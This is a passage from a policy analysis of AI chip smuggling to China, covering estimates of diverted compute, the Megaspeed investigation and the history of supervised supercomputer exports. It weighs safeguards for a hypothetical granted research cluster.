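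Both results come from simulations that use random values for the uncertain quantities, like ChinaTalk's simulation of rented compute. Epoch averaged the two sets of results, giving more weight to the first, and reached a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's.

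Averaging also narrowed the interval, which is justified only if the two estimates have different sources of error. They may share some, because both depend on what a few reporters found, and some servers that the Financial Times found on sale in 2025 may also be the ones in the Supermicro case. The interval is therefore probably too narrow.

### Chips or H100-equivalents, one year or two

Epoch's median is almost five times the estimate in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which is about 140,000. But CNAS was counting chips, of any speed, and only those smuggled in 2024. Its range was also very wide, from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch's comparison of the medians, which includes a later estimate by ChinaTalk, shows much less disagreement:

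| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, chips | 136,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk, chips | – | 216,000 | 378,000 |
| Epoch AI, chips | 169,000 | 280,000 | 466,000 |
| Epoch AI, H100-equivalents | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

(Medians of separate years do not add up exactly to the median of the total.)

Epoch's figure for 2024 is only about a quarter higher than CNAS's. Most of the remaining gap exists because Epoch also counts 2025, when smugglers moved more chips. Epoch estimates that about half of that year's chips were from the faster Blackwell generation.

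The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Epoch based its model of the Chinese market on CNAS's model, and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024. CNAS also tried a simpler check and found 132 online listings for restricted chips in China. These implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Grunewald also worked on the CNAS model, so this is another related estimate.

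### What the customs records add

Customs statistics are a more independent source. When servers go from Malaysia to China, both countries should record them. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares the two sets of records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

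Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction, because the exporter has a reason to lie to Malaysian customs and the importer has much less reason to lie to Chinese customs. Malaysian officials have caught one such false declaration. According to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), someone had declared the servers as electrical components before re-exporting them to another Asian country. If officials had missed that shipment, it would not have appeared as servers in Malaysia's statistics.

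There are innocent explanations too. Malaysia has a real server industry, and TrendForce (2025) reports that Supermicro's new capacity in the state of Johor can produce up to 5,000 server racks a month. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record the destination they know about. If a factory in Johor sold ordinary servers to a dealer in Hong Kong, who sold them on to a Chinese bank, China would record an import from Malaysia, but Malaysia would record an export to Hong Kong. Import values also include freight and insurance, though that would add only a few per cent.

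If the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled AI servers, it would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case, or a little over a quarter of Epoch's median estimate. The trade data therefore fit the estimate but don't confirm it, and they would also fit a considerably lower one.

Shipments whose records name a restricted chip are stronger evidence, but they add up to far less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, found 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, and thinks its totals almost certainly understate the problem.

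Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Such a fingerprint might identify the type of chip, but a chip rented lawfully in another country would presumably leave the same one.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed accounts for nearly two-fifths of the computing power in Epoch's list of cases, but no court has ruled on its case. Nvidia approved the company as a partner within four days of its creation in 2023, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), and it became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia. By November 2025, it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 AI chips. Megaspeed rented out chips, including to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which American rules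 generally allowed.

American officials became suspicious of Megaspeed when its imports seemed too large for the data centres it had disclosed, Tom's Hardware reports. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company in person. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments confirmed all this in a joint statement in November 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). They did not announce any finding that chips had gone to China.

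The main evidence that chips are missing is that Nvidia's inspectors catalogued hardware containing about 86,000 of Megaspeed's chips, 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported. Epoch's list includes all 50,000, but its simulation allows for the possibility that none reached China. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had since checked more warehouses where the missing hardware was stored, but it did not say how many chips it found.

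Other reports cast doubt on Nvidia's count. Nvidia told American officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc, citing a Bloomberg investigation, adds that Megaspeed bought 50,000 more chips through hardware partners than Nvidia had stated. That difference is an error in a sales figure, so it would be wrong to add it to the 50,000 chips that inspectors had not found.

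The halt to sales may not have stopped the supply either. According to trade records that Stanciuc cites, Megaspeed brought at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips into Malaysia in November 2025, five months after the halt. Nvidia says its ban is still in place, apart from spare parts that the Commerce Department has allowed. If the records and Nvidia's statement are both accurate, the chips probably came from someone else who already had them.

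A much larger allegation appeared in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* relays a report by The Information that Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, helped move 240,000 banned chips into China through a network of companies connected to Megaspeed. That is over 100,000 more than Megaspeed itself is known to have imported, so many would have had to come through other companies. Most of the 240,000 were reportedly H100s and H200s, whereas Epoch thinks the 50,000 missing chips were mostly Blackwells. Both allegations could be true, but they seem to concern largely different chips, so neither is much evidence for the other.

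Megaspeed denies diverting chips and repeated its denial the day after the report of 240,000, according to ABC Color's *Megaspeed rechaza las acusaciones por el desvío de chips Nvidia* (2026). China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes an earlier statement in which the company said that American, Malaysian and Nvidia inspectors had found no evidence of violations. Nvidia has called the claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked". That is hard to reconcile with a criminal investigation that is still open, though an open investigation does not establish guilt.

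Investigations elsewhere have not settled the matter. Singapore's police investigated suspected false declarations about where servers were going. In February 2026, they found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence, but issued a warning for inaccurate statements during the inquiry, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported hardware. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count all its chips. A complete count with serial numbers could settle whether the 50,000 chips are missing, if others can check it.

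### A case with a guilty plea

Bloomberg's *US Detains Two Men Accused of Smuggling Nvidia AI Gear to China* (2025) reports that Alan Hao Hsu, the owner of a Houston company, pleaded guilty to smuggling in a case about a network that allegedly tried to send at least $160 million of H100s and H200s to China under false labels. Two other men were charged. Hsu was on bond awaiting sentencing when the US Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* was last updated, in January 2026.

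Epoch, relying on the plea agreement, counts 1,776 chips from Hsu's company as having reached China. At about $25,000 each, the price in two other cases on Epoch's list, $160 million would buy 6,400 chips. The two figures do not conflict, because the larger one covers everything the network allegedly tried to send, but a headline value can imply far more chips than arrived. Even so, 1,776 H100s is more than the research centre's whole grant. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 16 days.

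The larger Supermicro case is at an earlier stage. A co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged the company itself, according to Fortune (2026). Altogether, the American government says it has charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current Trump administration.

### Which checks failed

Checks at the point of sale seem to have failed most often. Four days is very little time to find out who is behind a new company. In October 2026, American officials reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's anti-smuggling efforts (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the front company had nowhere to store or use most of the servers it ordered. If so, asking where the buyer would house and power the servers could have made a seller suspicious, since 1,000 H100-equivalents need about a megawatt.

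Checks on shipments have had some success. Malaysia made its $12.2 million interception after introducing permits for American AI chips in 2025, and American authorities disrupted attempts to smuggle ten supercomputers and, separately, 50 H200s. These quantities are small compared with the gap in the trade data. Customs officers must rely on the declaration unless they open the crate, and CNAS reports that smugglers have relabelled shipments as tea or toys.

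Site inspections by three different bodies failed to settle the question at Megaspeed. An inspector needs a full list of the chips and of every place they might be, and must count them all at about the same time. The purpose of the visit also matters. Nvidia's staff visited one broker because its order of 2,400 H100s was so large, but they came to check that the equipment was properly installed, and Epoch counts the order as diverted despite the visit.

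Resale faces hardly any checks because Chinese law permits the trade. A supplier would have to discover the loss before the chips are resold, for example through an inspection or a location check. American enforcement also has little funding. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while the export-control office had about $55 million a year for enforcement.

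Megaspeed's role complicates the case for hosted access, because it was itself a host. According to CNAS, real cloud companies that act as fronts are one of the two main routes for large-scale smuggling. If a supplier had placed the research centre's grant with such a company, the centre could have kept every promise while the operator sold the servers. Hosting prevents the recipient from removing the chips, but the supplier still needs an operator it can trust.

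### Would a granted cluster go the same way?

The smuggling figures do not give a loss rate for aid. If granted chips disappeared at the 3 per cent rate that Epoch estimates for the world's AI compute, the centre would lose about 30 chips, which would take more than two and a half years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the 37 per cent rate alleged for Megaspeed, it would lose 370, which could do it in eleven weeks. But the 3 per cent rate includes the data centres of companies such as Google and Microsoft, which have little reason to sell their chips to smugglers, and the 37 per cent rate comes from a company that attracted attention because its chips seemed to be missing.

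Diversion should be less likely under a grant. The buyers in these cases were companies, often new ones, that chose their suppliers and could hide their owners. The research centre would be a public body that the supplier had chosen, at one published address, and the supplier could record every chip's serial number before delivery. An inspector could check the centre's 125 servers in a morning, whereas Megaspeed's inventory has been in dispute for a year. The centre's staff and the clinics that relied on the machine would also notice if it went missing.

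The small size of the grant is less reassuring. A thousand chips would add only 0.15 per cent to Epoch's median estimate of smuggled compute, so losing them would hardly affect the frontier. But on Epoch's assumptions, a single dealer could sell them all within a year, and if training runs above 10^24 FLOP were banned, the buyer would have enough chips for a banned run. A programme with a hundred such grants would also have to monitor a hundred sites.

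The financial temptation could be greater than in the commercial cases. The order of 2,400 H100s sold for about $50,000 a chip, so the centre's grant might have fetched $50 million at that price. A corrupt official would keep nearly all the proceeds, because he wouldn't have to buy the chips first as a smuggler does. The price will fall as the chips age, but demand extends beyond China. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* found Chinese companies offering restricted chips to Russia, though the offers don't show that any chips were delivered.

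Idle chips would be especially easy to steal. If the centre's building had no reliable electricity or its engineers had left, servers might sit in their crates for months, and a theft might go unnoticed. The supplier could reduce this risk by sending 30 servers first and the rest only after inspectors had seen those 30 running.

Weak inspection is probably the greatest disadvantage. Malaysia has a large electronics industry and a customs service used to handling its products, yet the United States still asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, as Fortune (2025) reports. Many states that would qualify for a grant have fewer inspectors and less experience with such equipment. The new American licence requirements cover some deliveries, but a licence does not ensure that anyone inspects the chips once they are installed.

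Recipient governments may also have a conflict of interest. Singapore and Malaysia could investigate Megaspeed as an ordinary private company, but if officials in the recipient's government had sold the centre's chips, the local police might be ordered not to investigate. The supplier would therefore need the right to send outside inspectors at short notice, and someone other than the recipient would have to pay for them.

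## Computers exported under supervision since the 1980s

From the 1980s, the United States let a few countries it did not fully trust buy supercomputers, on condition that they ran only approved work and accepted outside monitors in the computer room. American officials worried mostly about nuclear weapons and missiles, because a computer that forecasts the weather can also simulate a warhead. Suppliers of AI chips face the same difficulty, since their chips can also be used for both harmless and dangerous work.

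### The weather computer in New Delhi

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. According to *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, a December 1986 report in The Christian Science Monitor, such a machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours. Less powerful computers took more than 150 hours, so over six of the ten days would have passed before the forecast was ready. But India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and its main arms supplier was the Soviet Union. US officials feared that the technology would reach Moscow, or that India would use the computer for military work against Pakistan, an American ally.

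The United States refused to sell India the two-processor Cray X-MP/24 it had asked for, but agreed in October 1987 to sell the single-processor X-MP/14 for $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. A minister told the Rajya Sabha (1987), the upper house of India's parliament, that the two models used identical processors. The refusal therefore limited India's computing power rather than protecting a secret design. A weapons calculation might take twice as long on one processor, but India could still run it, so the conditions of use mattered more than the choice of model.

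Accounts of those conditions differ. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the United States had apparently dropped its demands for American operators and surprise inspections, which India considered an infringement of its sovereignty. But *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the United States imposed strict conditions, barred the computer from space and nuclear research, and kept it under direct American security until 1994. Both accounts could be right if the final agreement was stricter than the tentative one of 1986, or if American guards watched a machine that Indians operated.

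Cray also maintained the computer under the agreement. Ahmed (1997), in *C-Dac, Cray Vie For Computer Deal*, reports that the weather centre was still paying 25 million rupees (about $700,000) a year for maintenance. Cray could therefore have put the machine's future in doubt by withdrawing its engineers.

The best evidence that the conditions worked is a 1992 Times of India report that the centre had turned away engineers who wanted to make "urgent calculations" for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray officials cited the incident as proof that the safeguards worked, according to a 1993 Washington Post article by Stuart Auerbach, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021). Cray had an interest in saying so, since it had been trying to sell India another machine, but the original complaint came from the Indian side, which had no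 reason to flatter the Americans. No misuse of the weather computer seems to have become public, but without public logs, it remains possible that a breach went unnoticed or that both governments kept one quiet.

Cray built the second machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore but never delivered it. Officials in Washington argued for two years about how to prevent its diversion, and India withdrew in December 1992. By then India had spent $10 million, the price of the Cray, on developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked as many as 256 small, readily available computers. Auerbach reports that the latest version was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had agreed to buy, and cost $350,000. The Param was less useful than its raw power suggests because buyers had to adapt their own programs to it, but India could use it for anything, including nuclear work.

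So the supervised computer may have been used only as agreed while the country's weapons engineers found another computer. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) reports that opponents of the second sale credited the delay with holding back India's covert nuclear programme. Neither side could show how much difference a second Cray would have made.

### What a safeguard plan required

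The general American system for such sales, the Supercomputer Safeguard Plan, dates from 1984, soon after Japan also began to make supercomputers. It began as informal guidelines that officials and manufacturers negotiated case by case. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), by an American and Russian group, divides the plan's measures into "hard" controls, which try to prevent misuse, and "soft" controls, which try to detect it. The hard controls included strict limits on who could enter the room or receive a password, advance selection of the programs that could run, and a ban on connections to networks or remote terminals. The soft controls included daily inspection of the usage logs and a record of how each program behaved.

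A later standard version, from the 2000s, appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*. The buyer had to sign it, and its main terms were:

| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Users | Security staff approve each user and change passwords at unpredictable intervals |
| Jobs | Only activities approved by the US government; security staff inspect programs as necessary and remove any that break the terms |
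| Logs | Security staff inspect them and keep at least two years of records |
| Remote use | Forbidden without US permission |
| Hardware | No resale, move to another user or increase in power without US permission |
| Inspection | US officials may come at short notice, analyse any program and check any user |

If applied to the research centre, these terms would cover forbidden work by its own staff, borrowed accounts and the removal of chips. But the security staff who read the logs could be the buyer's own employees, and an inspector would then be checking records kept by the buyer. Most commercial buyers only had to certify that they would use the computer properly.

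The plans also had no good way to detect disguised work. Goodman and colleagues point out that logs record who ran which program and for how long, but not what problem the program was solving. In November 1994, the United States approved the sale of a Cray supercomputer to a network of Israeli universities, some of which had worked on nuclear weapons and missiles, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*. The Wisconsin Project, an American group that campaigned for tighter controls, reported that the universities could use the machine to design aircraft, which involves airflow calculations that even an expert would struggle to tell from missile work. A critic writing in The Washington Post made a similar point about fusion research, which can use the same computations as the design of a hydrogen bomb. AI inspectors face much the same problem in telling permitted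 fine-tuning from forbidden training.

Cray said its staff would have access to the Israeli machine at all times, but the company would not monitor it constantly and could not disable it. If someone ran a large, suspicious calculation, the US government could ask the Israeli government for a copy. That remedy is weak if the Israeli government had ordered the calculation.

During the same dispute, the US Department of Energy supported the sale of the large shared Cray but opposed the sale of several smaller computers to individual universities, arguing that a scientist doing weapons work would be less likely to be detected on a small in-house machine. A compute-sharing programme faces a similar choice between one regional cluster and ten small ones.

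Goodman and colleagues thought diversion was least likely if the computer stayed in the United States or another NATO country and foreigners used it on site or remotely. They admitted that it would still be difficult to tell one application from another under this kind of hosted access. For machines in Russia, they proposed starting with a small one under joint supervision and adding processors and memory each year if nobody broke the rules. Russian and Western researchers would work on projects in pairs, so that the monitors included people who understood the programs. The research centre could adopt this pairing quite easily, for instance by having a scientist from a university in another member state work on each project.

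### Machines in Russian weapons laboratories

The best-known failures of the 1990s involved computers that had no safeguard plan. In October 1995, the Clinton administration relaxed the export rules for countries such as Russia and China. Exporters no longer needed a licence to sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian customers there. MTOPS, or million theoretical operations per second, was the measure of computer speed in export rules at the time. The limit for military customers was 2,000 MTOPS, and exporters decided for themselves whether a customer was civilian or military.

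In September 1996, the American company Silicon Graphics sent four computers worth $650,000 to an institute at Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's main nuclear weapons laboratories, according to the Arms Control Association. The company had no licence to export them. Silicon Graphics (1997) said it had understood that the institute would use the machines for environmental research. A brief check would have raised concerns. Johnston notes that the institute's own website described its work on nuclear explosives, and that a US Commerce Department handbook listed it as a weapons facility.

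The sale became known in February 1997 because Russia's atomic energy minister announced it and boasted about the machines' speed, not because an inspection uncovered it. The machines ran at about 4,500 MTOPS, but auditors later calculated that they could reach 9,000 or perhaps 14,000 if linked together, above even the civilian limit. Silicon Graphics eventually pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $1 million in criminal fines and a $182,000 civil penalty, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced.

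Around the time of the Silicon Graphics sale, the White House refused Hewlett-Packard and IBM licences for similar orders from the same laboratory, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*. The two companies that asked permission lost the business, and the laboratory bought from Silicon Graphics, which had not asked.

In 1996, IBM's Moscow subsidiary also sold 17 computers without licences to Arzamas-16, another Russian weapons laboratory. *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (Miller, 1998) reports that the subsidiary told IBM's headquarters the computers were for oil-field research, but later admitted it had reason to believe the laboratory would use them for nuclear weapons. A judge fined the subsidiary $8.5 million, the legal maximum, but Russia declined to return the computers. If the laboratory had instead rented time on a machine in California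 from an American company, the company could have ended its access.

These cases show how important it is to identify the buyer correctly before delivery. A public research centre chosen by the supplier would be harder to misidentify, but it could still happen if the centre shared a campus with a military institute. The cases aren't evidence that safeguard plans fail, since nobody applied one.

### Checks on machines in China

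China had also bought American supercomputers, and an American official told Congress in April 1997 that 47 were in use there. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Missile Site Gets U.S. Supercomputer*, Silicon Graphics had sold one to the Chinese Academy of Sciences without a licence, and it was about twice as powerful as the computer sold to Russia.

Congress responded in November 1997 with a law that required exporters to give notice of sales to such countries, and the Commerce Department to check the machines after delivery. Congress's audit agency, GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), reported in *Export Controls* (1999) that exporters had shipped 390 high-performance computers covered by the law in the 1998 fiscal year, and that the department had completed checks on 104 of them, or 27 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of the other 286 were in China. The Chinese government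 had allowed no such visits until it agreed to some in June 1998, and many of the exports did not meet the terms of that agreement.

All 104 completed checks were favourable, but they were not a random sample, because inspectors had checked the computers they could reach. The same result in a random sample would suggest that at most about 3 per cent of the machines had been diverted. A check still under way had already found signs that two computers had gone to a military user. A programme that can inspect only cooperative recipients would produce similarly reassuring figures.

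Johnson (2000), testifying for GAO, explained that visits to exported computers confirmed where a machine was but, as usually conducted, did not verify how it was being used. He added that the Commerce Department had not visited machines exported to China before the June 1998 arrangement and thought it futile to try. A supplier that wants access to the research centre's building should therefore secure that right in writing before it ships any servers.

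### How ordinary computers caught up

According to Johnston, supervision worked fairly well at first because early supercomputers were large and rare, and relied on their makers for support. In the early 1990s, Cray had just over 300 of its main models in use worldwide, few enough to keep track of every one. But by then buyers could get similar performance by linking ordinary processors, as India did. Goodman and colleagues noted that tens or hundreds of these processors fitted in a suitcase, and that manufacturers had made over a million of one suitable type. They recommended much looser controls on any product that had sold 100,000 units.

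The US government kept raising the speed at which its rules applied. In the early 1990s, security safeguards covered computers from 195 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second). In 1995, exporters could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in Russia or China without a licence. By 2002, exporters had to report sales to such countries for checks after delivery only if the computer exceeded 85,000 MTOPS (Federal Register, 2002). These figures belong to different rules, but the last is more than 400 times the first. In one review, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed among its aims a policy that would stay effective "for at least six months".

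Each increase in the speed threshold released machines from supervision, regardless of how their owners used them. The October 1995 change cut the number of individual licences for supercomputer exports by almost 90 per cent, according to a 1998 U.S. Senate hearing. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* describes a sale that a government committee had voted against because American staff could not enter the site. Under the new rules, the computer was no longer fast enough to need a security plan, so the government could approve the sale even though the site remained closed to American staff.

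As of August 2026, the Export Administration Regulations still required a signed safeguard plan with licence applications to send high-performance computers to a long list of countries.

AI chips are more like the mass-produced processors than the Crays, because suppliers sell them by the million. But a few ordinary processors could do useful weapons calculations in the 1990s, whereas a large training run still needs many fast chips for a long time. If training runs above 10^26 FLOP were banned, inspectors could therefore concentrate on large clusters for some years. With a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, they would have many places to watch from the start, and more as chips improved. American officials kept the number of computers they had to monitor manageable by raising their threshold, but an agreement meant to halt progress could not do the same without defeating its purpose.

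### AI chips for the Gulf

The United States has recently approved much larger deliveries to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati technology company, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed one, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. If each chip counts as 2.5 H100s, each company may buy about 87,500 H100-equivalents, nearly ninety times the research centre's grant. At 40 per cent utilisation, that many chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in eight hours and one of 10^26 in about 33 days. The allowances are therefore too large to keep either company below a high compute limit, as a small grant could in theory.

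American companies also operate chips in the region themselves. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the Emirates and licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more. Together these equal roughly 26,000 H100s. The two governments announced a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, and press reports described a plan to allow up to 500,000 advanced chips a year into the country, a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies.

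The sales to G42 and Humain are closer to delivered hardware, while Microsoft's customers there get hosted access to its machines. The American government attached security and reporting requirements to the sales but did not detail them in its announcement, so they are hard to compare with the old safeguard plans, which specified who could hold a password and how long to keep a log. The new requirements seem mainly intended to keep the chips and their computing power away from China. They are not known to forbid frontier training, and the American companies involved want to use the region for advanced AI.

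There seems to be no public audit of whether the recipients have complied. No breach has been reported, but that is weak evidence of compliance so soon after the approvals, particularly when both governments want the projects to succeed. In the Chinese case, outsiders learned how few checks had taken place because Congress had ordered the checks and GAO counted them. A similar count for the Gulf would reveal few commercial secrets. It would give the number of chips delivered, the number of chips inspectors had seen and the number of customers they had reviewed.

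### Could the Indian conditions work for the research centre?

The New Delhi computer stood at one site and had one main purpose. American personnel apparently watched it, and Cray could withdraw its engineers. These conditions also appear in proposals of the time, but this is the only well-documented machine on which they all seem to have held. Because they applied together, we can't tell from this case which mattered most. India also hoped to buy more American computers, which may have encouraged it to comply as much as any guards did.

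The research centre could easily keep the machine at a single site, but limiting it to a single purpose would be harder. A weather office runs much the same forecasting program every day, so a missile calculation would stand out in the log, whereas the centre's staff may write a new program every week. The centre could run its routine services, such as the translation system for clinics, on one part of the machine under light supervision, and have monitors concentrate on the servers used for research.

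Resident monitors would be affordable for one grant. Keeping one monitor on duty day and night takes about five people. If each cost $200,000 a year, they would cost $1 million a year for chips worth about $25 million. A hundred such grants would need 500 monitors, more than the IAEA employs as nuclear inspectors. The monitors would also need to be able to read training code, and people who can do that earn far more in industry.

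The threat of withholding service would probably give the supplier less leverage than it gave Cray. The centre's servers will need spare parts, but they are mass-produced, many engineers can repair them, and a dealer could sell the centre used components. Withholding the next shipment would put more pressure on the centre. Under the plan by Goodman and colleagues, a recipient that kept to the rules could expect a better machine every year, so one that cheated would lose those upgrades as well as the chips it already had.
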